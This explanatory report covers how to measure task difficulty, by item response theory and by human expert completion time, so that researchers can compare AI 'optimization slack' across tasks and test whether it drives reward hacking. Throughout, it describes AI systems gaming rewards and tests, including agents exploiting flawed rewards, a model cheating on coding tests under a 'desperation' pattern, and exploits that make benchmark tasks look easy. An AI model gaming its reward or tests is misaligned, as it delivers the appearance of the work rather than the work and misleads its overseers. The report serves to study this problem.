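# Scales of Task Difficulty for Comparing Optimization Slack Across Tasks

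## What optimization slack is and why it needs a scale of difficulty

Optimization slack is the capacity a trained AI system has beyond what a task requires. A language model that can solve olympiad mathematics problems has a lot of slack on long division and little or none on an open research problem. Slack matters to AI safety because researchers suspect that it affects how often a system cheats, though they disagree about whether it makes cheating more or less frequent. To settle the disagreement, they need to measure slack on many kinds of task, which they cannot do without first putting a number on each task's difficulty.

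### Reward as a proxy

Developers train current systems partly by reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a reward function scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The system's policy is its whole way of behaving. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the recent progress of reasoning models to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a variety in which a program checks each answer. The program might run tests on code or compare a mathematical result with an answer key.

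The developers want working software, but they reward passing tests, which is what the program checks. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend treating a reward function as a proxy for the true objective. They connect the problems this causes to Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. For example, exam marks track understanding until the incentive to score well is strong enough that students cheat. In small artificial environments, they trained policies on imperfect proxies under rising optimisation pressure, meaning that each policy favoured high proxy reward more strongly and behaved less randomly. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward fell from a peak as the pressure rose.

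Reward hacking is gaining the measured reward without doing the task as intended. The stock example is a boat in a racing game that circles to collect power-ups and ignores the course. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supplied a formal definition. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

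J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Suppose someone wants an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen cleaned and values them equally, but rewards a robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. Rewarding the attic and the bedroom equally makes the pair unhackable, because no single room can then outscore two. Unhackable pairs are rare, however. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a pair is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant.

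Almost any useful proxy therefore permits hacking in principle. Whether a particular system hacks depends on which policies it can find and how hard the honest ones are to find.

### Two senses of slack

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had already applied the word "slack" to AI training in *On "slack" in training*, a section of his report *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses it to describe how relentlessly training pushes a model towards maximum reward, and how much less-than-maximal behaviour it allows. If some kind of model would earn less reward than its capabilities allow, that is a strong argument that training will not produce it when slack is low, but a weak one when slack is high. Carlsmith compares low slack to a financial firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and high slack to a firm whose staff drink martinis at lunch and make money now and then. He admits that he has no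 good way to make the distinction much more precise, and that thinking in these terms may be misleading.

Optimization slack is a system's capacity minus a task's requirement, so it describes one system paired with one task. The literature has no standard definition of it, so any formula for it has to be built from established parts. The nearest published precedent is in work on matching AI agents to jobs. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) defines a margin, "capability minus demand", that is positive when the agent comfortably exceeds what a test item requires. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (2023) had earlier modelled the chance of success as σ(capability − demand), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Under that model, a margin of 0 gives a 50% chance of success, a margin of 2 gives 88% and a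 margin of 4 gives 98%. Both papers use the margin to predict success, and treating a surplus as a possible cause of cheating goes beyond that use.

Slack in one sense can exist without slack in the other. If a reward deducts points for every wasted word, a model that solves the task easily has plenty of spare capacity, but the training still has little tolerance. With a plain pass-or-fail reward, the two usually occur together. Once every attempt passes, all attempts earn the same reward, so the reward no longer favours one way of passing over another. In the experiments in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, outcome-only rewards saturated within a few steps and gave training little signal after that. Spare capacity can therefore create slack in Carlsmith's sense, which is probably why discussions of the subject switch between the two senses.

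### Why raw effort will not do as a measure

Counting effort directly, in tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), steps or computation, isn't enough to measure slack. For example, how much slack a model has with a million spare tokens depends on how difficult the task is.

A million more tokens is a lot for a problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the first version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at about 12,000 tokens per problem, so a million would be enough for about eighty more attempts. For a software repair, a million may be very little. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models as agents on real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Two of the models used, on average, over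 1.5 million more tokens than a third did on the same repairs. Agentic coding used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code, but that doesn't mean the repairs are 3,500 times as hard. The difference arises largely because the agent feeds its whole history back in at every round.

The token count also varies within a single task. The May 2025 release of DeepSeek-R1 used about 23,000 tokens per AIME problem, nearly double the earlier figure, although the problems had not become twice as hard. Bai and colleagues found that token use differed by up to a factor of thirty between runs on the same repair. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that token use depends on the model, the programming language and the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and runs it as an agent), and only weakly on difficulty as experts rate it.

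Step counts are not much better as a measure of difficulty, because they depend partly on how the task is described. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), reducing a full task specification to a plain prose description raised the number of turns by 16.4% and token spend by 29.7%, even though the bug to fix was the same. Measures of computation are also distorted by model size, since a larger model does more arithmetic per token and so appears to need more computation for an identical solution.

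### Two opposed hypotheses

Slack matters outside accounting mainly because it may affect behaviour. Two hypotheses predict that it does, but in opposite directions.

On one view, spare capacity lets a system search for exploits, because a system that needs all its capacity to pass honestly has none left to explore flaws in the grader. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, gave this idea an early experimental form. They define optimization power as the effective search space of policies open to an agent, and varied it through model size, training time, the fineness of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. Across nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments, the true reward dropped in five cases. In one traffic simulation, the agent was rewarded for high average speed, though the designers wanted short commutes. Small networks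 learned to merge cars onto the highway. Larger ones stopped cars on the ramp, which kept highway traffic fast but delayed the people waiting to merge. In four of the nine cases, the change came abruptly at a threshold model size. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) similarly concludes from a collection of anecdotes that designers can rely less on the usual constraints as optimizers become more capable.

This evidence supports the hypothesis less directly than it seems to. Pan and colleagues made the agents stronger but kept the tasks the same, so slack and raw capability rose together, and the design can't separate their effects. An exploit also has its own difficulty, so a system could have ample slack on the intended task and still be unable to carry out the hack. *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* points out that many recent hacks would have been too hard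 for any model from before 2024, even one inclined to try them.

The opposing hypothesis is that training on hard tasks makes a model fixate on the score, and that the model carries this fixation into other settings. Developers choose hard tasks because models learn most from tasks near the limit of their ability. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn, describes these as tasks a model probably fails in one try but passes at least once in 64. On a task that hard, anything the model does that fails to raise the reward lowers its chance of success. For example, it gets no reward for admitting that it is stuck, or for attending to what the user meant when the tests check something else. Training therefore gradually removes every inclination that competes with the score, whereas on an easy task those inclinations could survive. The remedy would be to train on easier tasks,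 which the model already solves perhaps once in four tries, and to accept some loss of capability.

Some evidence from inside a model fits this story. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponds to the concept of desperation. When researchers gave the model coding tasks with requirements it could not legitimately meet, the pattern strengthened after each failure, peaked when the model considered a cheat, and subsided once the cheat passed the tests. Artificially strengthening the pattern increased reward hacking, and strengthening a "calm" pattern reduced it. This shows a causal link within a single attempt, but not that months of training on hard tasks leave a lasting disposition to cheat. 1a3orn makes that further inference but calls it speculative, and the same post offers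 a rival explanation, that many training environments never reward a model for giving up and going back to the user.

Carlsmith's essay predates this dispute but contains a reply to the argument for more slack. He leans towards less slack, though without much confidence, because it makes the result of training easier to predict. Relying on slack to produce good behaviour seems to him like wishful thinking. If human raters sometimes reward dishonest answers, and training is loose enough that the model need not learn to give them, there must still be some reason for the model to depart from maximum reward by being honest rather than in some other way. He allows that there may be a reason, for instance that "just be honest" is a simpler policy than its rivals. The case for training less hard depends on some such reason, because leaving room for good inclinations helps only if the model has them.

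A formal model shows how both hypotheses could be partly right. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an agent that divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, only some of which are measured by its evaluator. Wang and Huang prove that the agent puts too little effort into the unmeasured ones. Suppose two dimensions matter equally and quality grows as the square root of effort, but the evaluation leads the agent to give the measured dimension a weight of 1 and the other a weight of ½. The agent then divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights, 80% to 20%, while the designer would want an even split. Doubling the budget doubles the effort on the neglected dimension, so more slack helps there, but the split stays at 80 to 20. Wang and Huang also conjecture that beyond some threshold of capability, an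 agent switches from gaming the evaluation to degrading it. Hacking might therefore ease as slack grows, then worsen again past that threshold.

Later experiments have not settled whether the effect of slack is positive or negative. *SpecBench* (2026) finds smaller hacking gaps in stronger models, and *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) finds that a model better at producing proofs bluffs less. A proper test has to vary slack across coding, mathematics and long agentic work, which requires a common measure of slack.

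### Matching each requirement with a capacity

Four measures of what a task requires are in use or could easily be adopted, and each has a natural counterpart that measures the system.

Item response theory, a statistical model from educational testing, uses a table of successes and failures to estimate a difficulty b for every task and an ability θ for every solver. Its unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. The time a human expert needs for a task pairs with an AI agent's time horizon, the human completion time at which a fitted curve predicts that the agent has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. The base solve rate p is the probability that one attempt by the base model, the model before the reinforcement learning in question, succeeds. It pairs with the KL divergence, which measures how far training has moved the model's distribution of outputs from where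 it began. Solution length pairs with the maximum number of tokens or actions the system may use.

| Scale | Requirement of the task | Capacity of the system | Slack built from the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item response theory | difficulty b, in logits | ability θ, in logits | θ − b |
| Human completion time | expert time t | time horizon h | log₂(h/t), in doublings |
| Base solve rate | −ln p, in nats | KL divergence D from the base model, in nats | D + ln p |
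| Solution length | length L, in tokens or actions | budget B, in the same unit | B − L |

The slack formula in the item response row is the best established. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes item response theory the same way, as a logistic function of the difference between capability and demand. The formulas in the other rows combine familiar quantities in an unfamiliar way. Zero slack means even odds of success for θ − b and for a 50% time horizon, but for length it means that the budget only just covers the solution.

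### Four tests for a scale

Whether slack figures support a comparison between tasks depends on four properties of the scale behind them.

A model's capacity and a task's requirement must be measured in the same unit. A formula can combine a model's time horizon with the time an expert needs for the task because both are in hours, but it can't combine the model's parameter count with the task's line count, however well those correlate with success.

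Comparing slack across tasks requires a difficulty scale on which equal steps mean the same thing throughout. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes the usual classification of scales, which comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. An ordinal scale, such as the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, gives only an order. An interval scale, such as Celsius, makes differences meaningful but not ratios, so an object at 60 degrees is not twice as hot as one at 30. Slack is a difference, so an ordinal scale cannot measure it. The choice between two reasonable scales also changes the answer. Going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task adds an hour, as does going from ten hours to eleven, but on a logarithmic scale the first step is more than seven times as large. The physicist Ernst Mach found the same problem with thermometers, because different fluids do not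 expand in proportion to one another. He concluded that we can say which fluid expands evenly only after choosing a standard.

Equal values on a difficulty scale must mean the same thing in every domain. The physicist Percy Bridgman held that a concept is nothing more than the operations used to measure it, so length measured by ruler and length measured by light pulse are two quantities until experiment shows that they agree. By the same reasoning, difficulty in coding and difficulty in mathematics are two quantities until shown to agree. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) addresses this problem by rating items from any benchmark against fixed levels of cognitive demand and taking a model's ability to be the level at which it succeeds half the time.

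The scale must measure what a task requires of a model that succeeds honestly, but the data usually record only success, so exploits can distort the scale. According to *Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, the research organisation Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions to its FrontierMath problems, and an OpenAI audit found that 18.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined had tests for functionality that the task description never mentioned. If an answer key is wrong, a model cannot pass by reasoning correctly, but it can pass by obtaining the key. The task is then recorded as easy, and the model appears to have ample slack on a problem it could not have passed honestly.

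## Difficulty estimated from which models succeed: item response theory

Examiners use item response theory (IRT) to compare pupils who took different exams. AI researchers apply it to a table of outcomes with a row for each model or agent, a column for each benchmark task, and a 1 for success or 0 for failure in each cell. Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, point out that ranking models by their row averages only scores them, and that measuring them requires numbers that correspond to an underlying property. A row average also depends on which tasks a model attempted. IRT tries to remove that dependence by estimating model abilities and task difficulties together.

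### From a table to abilities and difficulties

The simplest version is the one-parameter model, also called the Rasch model after the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, who published it in 1960. A model with ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty b with probability

P = σ(θ − b).

Here σ is the same logistic function as before, so θ = b gives an even chance of success. Each additional logit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7, anywhere on the scale.

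Suppose that three models attempt three tasks twenty times each, with these numbers of successes:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Model B | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Model C | 18 | 15 | 10 |

Model B's odds of success are 15 to 5 on task 1, even on task 2 and 5 to 15 on task 3, falling by a factor of three each time. The odds change by the same factor between neighboring entries in the other two rows and in every column. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.1, so abilities of −1.1, 0 and 1.1 for the models and difficulties of −1.1, 0 and 1.1 for the tasks reproduce the whole table.

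Real tables don't fit this neatly, so a program searches for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed outcomes most probable. It multiplies together P for every success and 1 − P for every failure, then adjusts all the abilities and difficulties at once to raise the product. It has to fit them jointly because we can't tell much about a task's difficulty from a failure without knowing the model's ability.

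Multiplying the probabilities assumes that outcomes are independent given ability and difficulty. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption often fails when tasks are paraphrases of each other or reward the same narrow trick. The fit then counts the same evidence several times.

Joint fitting is also unreliable when data are scarce. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the one-parameter model to 17 agentic benchmarks, with 5,230 tasks and 497 agents. They note that if an agent has few recorded outcomes, an error in its estimated ability can shift the estimated difficulties of the tasks it attempted in the wrong direction. To address this, they assume before looking at the data that abilities and difficulties follow bell curves centered on zero. Such an assumption is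 called a prior. However, *Item-response theory models*, a page in the manual for the statistical programming language Stan, reports that the results of one such fit were fairly sensitive to the prior even with 400 students and 100 questions.

### Fixing the origin and the unit

In the example, adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty wouldn't change any prediction, because the formula uses only the difference θ − b. The data therefore can't determine where zero lies, and researchers have to choose a zero point. Krsteski and Meyer set it at the average ability of their agents.

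The same freedom is a problem when the table splits into groups of agents and tasks with no results linking them. If one group of agents attempted only coding tasks and another only mathematics, one could shift the abilities and task difficulties of either group together without affecting the fit, so comparing the two groups would be meaningless. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), the full version of the same corpus with 30 benchmarks, therefore warns that abilities are comparable only between models whose benchmark coverage overlaps meaningfully.

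The two-parameter model adds a discrimination a for each task:

P = σ(a(θ − b)).

The higher a task's a, the more sharply it separates models just below its difficulty from those just above it. With a in the model, the unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every θ and b while halving every a leaves all predictions unchanged. Researchers usually fix the unit by giving abilities a standard deviation of 1. θ − b is then measured in standard deviations of ability within a particular population of models, and only the product a(θ − b) is in logits.

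### Slack in the one-parameter model

Rearranging the one-parameter equation gives slack directly:

θ − b = ln(P/(1 − P)).

Model C has a slack of 1.1 − (−1.1) = 2.2 logits on task 1, or nine-to-one odds of success, and a slack of 0 on task 3. The scale's origin is arbitrary, but it cancels in the subtraction. The term "slack" for this difference is not part of the established model.

The equation shows that one-parameter slack is just the log odds of success. Anyone who has run model C on task 1 many times can calculate it from the success rate, without IRT. So if a study of thoroughly tested models found that cheating rises with one-parameter slack, it would only have found that cheating rises with the success rate.

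In Krsteski and Meyer's corpus, each agent attempted each of its tasks 1.2 times on average, so most agent-task pairs have an observed success rate of 0% or 100%, for which the log odds are infinite. IRT gives a finite estimate by pooling each pair's results with the agent's results on other tasks and other agents' results on the same task.

Pooling also gives slack estimates for pairs of model and task that nobody has tried. Suppose model C had never attempted task 1. It is 1.1 logits ahead of model B on the other two tasks, and model B has a slack of 1.1 on task 1, so model C should have a slack of 2.2 and succeed about 18 times in 20. This is particularly useful for studying reward hacking, because a researcher can leave out a model's own attempts at a task so that a successful cheat doesn't count towards the slack meant to predict it.

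### Which version counts as slack when discrimination varies

In the two-parameter model, items with the same θ − b can have different odds of success, because the odds also depend on each item's discrimination, a. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs* gives an example of an item with a discrimination of about 2.45. If another item had the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.5, a model with ability two units above that difficulty would pass the first item 99% of the time and the second 73% of the time. One could therefore define slack as θ − b, which is the same for both items, or as a(θ − b), which is nearly five times larger for the first.

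There is a good case for using a(θ − b), because it is the log odds of success and doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit in which θ and b are measured. It is also the better guide to slack in Carlsmith's sense, the looseness of training, because a pass-or-fail reward differs between attempts only while some of them fail.

When the question is whether spare capacity leaves room to search for exploits, θ − b is a better measure of optimization slack than a(θ − b). Slack is capacity minus requirement, and discrimination (a) measures neither. Low discrimination often means that the outcome depends on something other than ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025) found that many items with low discrimination are mislabelled. Similarly, if a coding task's tests fail correct programs at random, even a very strong model would have only modest odds of passing, and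 a(θ − b) would be small although the model has plenty of skill to spare.

The two-parameter model may also rank tasks differently for different solvers. For example, a vague task might have a = 0.5 and b = 0, and a sharp one a = 2 and b = 0.5. A weak solver at θ = −2 passes the vague task 27% of the time and the sharp one less than 1% of the time. A strong solver at θ = 3 passes them 82% and 99% of the time, so the sharp task is harder only for the weak solver. This can't happen in the one-parameter model, where the gap in slack between two tasks is the same for every solver. Truong and Koyejo contrast a Rasch school, which treats such properties as a condition of measurement, with a descriptive approach, in which one picks whichever model suits the data.

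In practice, the choice between the one- and two-parameter versions affects task difficulties more than model rankings. Krsteski and colleagues found that the two versions ranked models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, compared the difficulty estimates for 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU and found a correlation of 0.894. Slack depends on both model ability and task difficulty, so two versions that rank models similarly can still give different slack estimates.

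The one-parameter model is the safer default for comparing slack across tasks. Its θ − b is both the difference between capacity and requirement and the log odds of success, so there is no need to choose between those two measures of slack. But if tasks differ in discrimination, leaving those differences out of the model distorts the estimated difficulties.

### How a good fit can hide bad difficulties

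A common way to check such a model is the response AUC, which is the probability that θ − b is higher for a randomly chosen successful attempt than for a randomly chosen failed one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. Krsteski and Meyer calculated it for their fitted difficulties, and again after replacing them with deliberately uninformative ones. They also checked how often each set of difficulties put two tasks from the same benchmark in the right order.

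| Difficulties used | Response AUC | Task pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted by the one-parameter model | 0.937 | 100% |
| Average of the task's benchmark | 0.806 | 0% |
| The same value for every task | 0.715 | 0% |
| Fitted values, shuffled among tasks | 0.610 | 50% |

The fitted difficulties count as correct by definition here, and ties count as wrong, so two rows show 0%. With every task set to the same difficulty, the AUC is still 0.715, far above guessing, because strong agents produce more of the successes. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty raises the AUC to 0.806 without any information about which tasks within a benchmark are hard.

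A high AUC is therefore poor evidence that the difficulty estimate for an individual task is correct. Someone who estimated slack from benchmark averages could report an AUC of 0.8 while assigning a model the same slack on a trivial software repair as on a nearly impossible one. Krsteski and Meyer recommend checking the order of tasks within each benchmark instead.

Even the AUC of 0.937 is limited evidence, because it describes the same outcomes that the model was fitted to. It also depends only on order, so doubling every slack figure would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't show whether a step from 1 to 2 logits means the same as a step from 3 to 4, which a comparison of slack requires.

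### Measuring a new model with few tasks

Once a benchmark has fitted difficulties, a new model doesn't need to attempt all of it. Hofmann and colleagues borrowed adaptive testing from education, where a computer chooses each question in light of the answers so far. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, uses the two-parameter model and ranks the remaining items by their Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer would narrow down the ability estimate:

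I = a² P(1 − P).

An item gives the most information about θ when θ = b, so the most useful item is one that the model has an even chance of passing. The estimate of θ rises after a correct answer, so the next item is harder, and falls after a wrong answer, so the next item is easier.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted difficulties on six benchmarks from the results of 102 language models, then tracked six other models through their initial training. To check validity, they tested how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that targets the same capability. With ten adaptively chosen items per benchmark, the prediction was off by an average of 10.1 places, compared with 20.0 for plain accuracy on ten random items. Adaptive selection also tends to avoid faulty questions, because they usually have low discrimination. On MMLU, a random sample of 100 questions contained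 an average of 0.75 mislabelled ones, while an adaptive sample contained 0.01.

The test can also stop when the estimate is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues stopped testing when the estimate's standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. For one model, this took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through.

The items that best measure a weak model's ability can be very different from those that best measure a strong model's. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the most informative half of a multilingual arithmetic benchmark for an ability of −1 and again for an ability of +1. Under the two-parameter model, 23% of the items in either half were in both, compared with an expected 33% for two halves chosen at random.

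Tasks are most informative when slack is zero. With equal discrimination, an attempt at a task with a slack of 4 logits provides about one-fourteenth as much information. A large slack estimate is therefore mostly an extrapolation, in which researchers estimate θ from tasks near the model's limit and subtract the difficulty of a much easier task. The result depends on the assumption that the same logistic curve holds over the whole distance.

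Hofmann and colleagues also tried a single scale for all six benchmarks, but it gave misleading results, so they kept a separate scale for each. For example, the model Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, and its score on the TruthfulQA benchmark fell. Its estimated ability on the shared scale rose, however, because the fit gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. A slack figure from that scale would have grown while the model was getting worse at the task.

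### Tasks that every model solves or fails

Suppose the example had a fourth task that all three models solved on all twenty attempts. A difficulty of −6 would fit these results well, but −7 would fit slightly better and −8 better still, so the best-fitting difficulty is minus infinity. For a task that every model fails, it is plus infinity.

A prior keeps the difficulty estimate finite, but the estimate then depends largely on the prior. Hofmann and colleagues note that items none of their calibration models solved all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the scale doesn't distinguish a slightly harder task from a hopeless one. A new model stronger than all the earlier ones soon reaches these items, so Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with new results.

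Other studies leave such tasks out. Krsteski and colleagues drop every task with uniform results before fitting, and *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), which links IRT difficulty to human completion time, excludes cybersecurity tasks that no model solved. This is sensible for estimating difficulty but unfortunate for studying slack, because the tasks that every model solves have the most slack and those that every model fails have the least. Both hypotheses about reward hacking make their clearest predictions at these extremes, so dropping the tasks removes the evidence that could separate them.

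A milder version of the problem arises when the solvers are too similar. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) discusses language models as substitutes for human test-takers. If the models' abilities vary too little, the difficulty estimates become unreliable, especially for easy items, and their range shrinks. Slack figures from such a scale would also be too close together.

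### Difficulty depends on who took the test

In theory, a Rasch difficulty doesn't depend on which models supplied the data. This holds only if the tasks' relative difficulty is the same for every model. Paquin and Jain tested this on MMLU with results from 1,000 openly available models. When they split the models randomly into halves and fitted each separately, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.992. When they compared 99 early models with 606 more recent ones, the correlation fell to 0.832. Estimation noise alone would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.967, so it explains only a little of the drop.

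The random split shows that the difficulty estimates are precise, but the split by date shows that they hold for a particular population of models. Tasks that were hard for one generation of models aren't always hard for the next. Difficulty also varies between model families. Paquin and Jain used the Llama family as a reference and compared it with other families at similar levels of ability. Between 30% and 45% of the questions were noticeably easier or harder for the other family than its ability would predict.

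*RIDE* (2025), by contrast, found that difficulty rankings were stable, but its test was much gentler than replacing one generation of models with another. It fitted difficulties for 2,000 items from the results of 35 models, then added two weaker models and refitted. The ranking of the items barely changed, with a rank correlation that rounds to 1.00, and adding five models also made little difference. The original 35 models supplied most of the data in every fit, so the result shows that a scale can remain stable under small updates but is little evidence about whether difficulties from 2024 apply to models from 2026.

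Refitting the scale with different models can therefore change a model's slack on a task even when neither the model nor the task has changed. Comparisons of slack should use figures from a single fit. They should also rely more on averages over many tasks than on any single task, which may suit the model's family unusually well or badly.

### What else ends up in the difficulty figure

The fit uses only successes and failures, so anything that makes success rarer raises b. According to Krsteski and Meyer, b may reflect feasibility, the strictness of the grader and the agents' familiarity with the task, among other things. Ability also reflects the quality of the scaffold and its tools. In their corpus, θ therefore describes an agent, meaning a model together with its scaffold, although *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to split it into two parts.

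Bad answer keys can greatly distort difficulty estimates. Paquin and Jain matched their MMLU difficulties against an independent check of 5,984 questions. The 374 flagged as erroneous had an average difficulty of +1.86, compared with −0.10 for the rest. Many of the flagged questions may be easy to answer correctly, but a model that does so gets no credit, so its slack on the intended question is much larger than θ − b indicates.

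Errors in the other direction are more dangerous for research on reward hacking, because successful exploits make a task look easy. Ge and colleagues point out that the tests in coding benchmarks sometimes let underspecified work pass. If many agents exploited such tests, hackable tasks would show both high slack and frequent hacking even if slack had no effect on behaviour.

Krsteski and Meyer propose a way to find tasks whose fitted difficulty is distorted. They predict each task's difficulty from its description and related features, without running any agents, and subtract the prediction from the fitted difficulty to get a residual, with both values in standard deviations within the benchmark. A large positive residual means that agents found the task harder than its description suggests, perhaps because it is infeasible or its grader is faulty. A large negative residual may mean that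 the agents had seen the solution in training.

They illustrate this with two software repairs from SWE-bench Verified that appear in an audit by OpenAI, which examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One repair's description omits necessary information. Agents solved it only 9% of the time, and its residual is +1.41. The other is an example of contamination, meaning that the task was probably in the models' training data. Agents solved it 72% of the time, and its residual is −0.56.

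Both residuals have the expected sign, but the cases are weaker evidence than they look. The predicted difficulty was 0.05 for both repairs, almost exactly the benchmark average, so the residuals show little more than that agents found one task hard and the other fairly easy. The predictor's accuracy is also modest. The rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty is about 0.40 on new tasks from familiar benchmarks and about 0.23 on benchmarks it hasn't seen. A large residual may therefore come from a broken task or just from a bad prediction, and someone still has to read the task to find out which.

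## Human expert completion time as the measure of difficulty

Researchers can also measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. If a repair takes a skilled programmer four hours, that figure stays the same whichever AI systems attempt the repair. An exploit that many agents share would lower the repair's fitted difficulty in item response theory, but wouldn't change the four-hour figure. Human time also gives a finite difficulty to tasks that every model solves or every model fails, where the fitted difficulties are worst. However, a task that takes people a long time isn't always hard for an AI system.

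Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa and colleagues introduced METR's time horizon measure in March 2025.

### How METR times a task

METR pays people to attempt its tasks and times them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' relevant experience. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as possible. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the 228 tasks in METR's earlier suite and reported that a task typically had about four human attempts.

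METR defines a task's human time as the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. Suppose three people complete a task in 30 minutes, one hour and two hours, and a fourth fails. METR drops the failure and takes the cube root of the product of the other three times, which is one hour. An ordinary average would give 70 minutes. The geometric mean suits a scale measured in doublings because someone who takes twice as long as usual exactly offsets someone who takes half as long.

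METR had no valid human time for 29% of the tasks in the earlier suite, sometimes because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

The people METR hires know little about the task when they start. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long the work would take a professional who already knew the project. So if a researcher takes a model's time horizon from METR but asks a project's own maintainers how long a repair took, the repair will look too short and the model will seem to have more slack than it has.

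### From human times to a time horizon

METR runs each AI agent several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

P = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the task's human time. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The slope β is the number of logits the agent gains each time t halves.

The horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks an agent can handle, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

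Values of β from different documents need converting before they can be compared. METR's March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions uses the same curve with an unspecified logarithm, but its formula for the 80% horizon, h(1/4)^(1/β), is correct only for the natural logarithm. Multiplying a slope from that note by ln 2 (about 0.69) converts it to logits per doubling. The horizon h is the same in both versions. Nguyen and Fithian write the curve as α − β log₂ t, which makes the horizon 2^(α/β).

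Claude Opus 4.6 has a typical slope, about 0.41 logits per doubling of human completion time. The March note gives it a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, and the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which is 3.4 doublings shorter. Between the 80% and 50% horizons, the odds of success fall from four-to-one to even, a drop of ln 4, or 1.39 logits.

### Slack in doublings

METR doesn't calculate slack, but its curve already contains the difference between a capacity and a requirement in the same unit:

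slack = log₂ h − log₂ t = log₂(h/t).

An agent with a two-hour horizon has a slack of 2 on a 30-minute task, because 30 minutes doubled twice is two hours. Its slack is 0 on a two-hour task and −2 on an eight-hour one.

The log odds of success equal slack times β. With Opus 4.6's slope, a slack of 2 doublings gives 0.82 logits, or a 70% chance of success. An agent with twice the slope would succeed 84% of the time with the same slack. This is the same choice as between θ − b and a(θ − b), except that the slope here belongs to the agent rather than the task.

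If all agents share one slope, as in the one-parameter model, slack in doublings and the log odds of success differ only by a constant factor, so the choice between them no longer matters. There is good evidence for fitting the curve this way. METR compared several methods by how well they predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit, and a single shared slope did best. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed this on eleven of twelve measures of predictive accuracy.

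For a single agent, the difference in slack between two tasks is log₂(h/t₁) − log₂(h/t₂) = log₂(t₂/t₁), which depends only on the human completion times. Errors in those times therefore distort comparisons between tasks, while errors in the horizon h distort comparisons between agents and judgments about whether an agent has any slack.

### Results as of November 2026

METR's latest measurements, published on 20 November 2026, cover public models' abilities relevant to speeding up AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the original suite.

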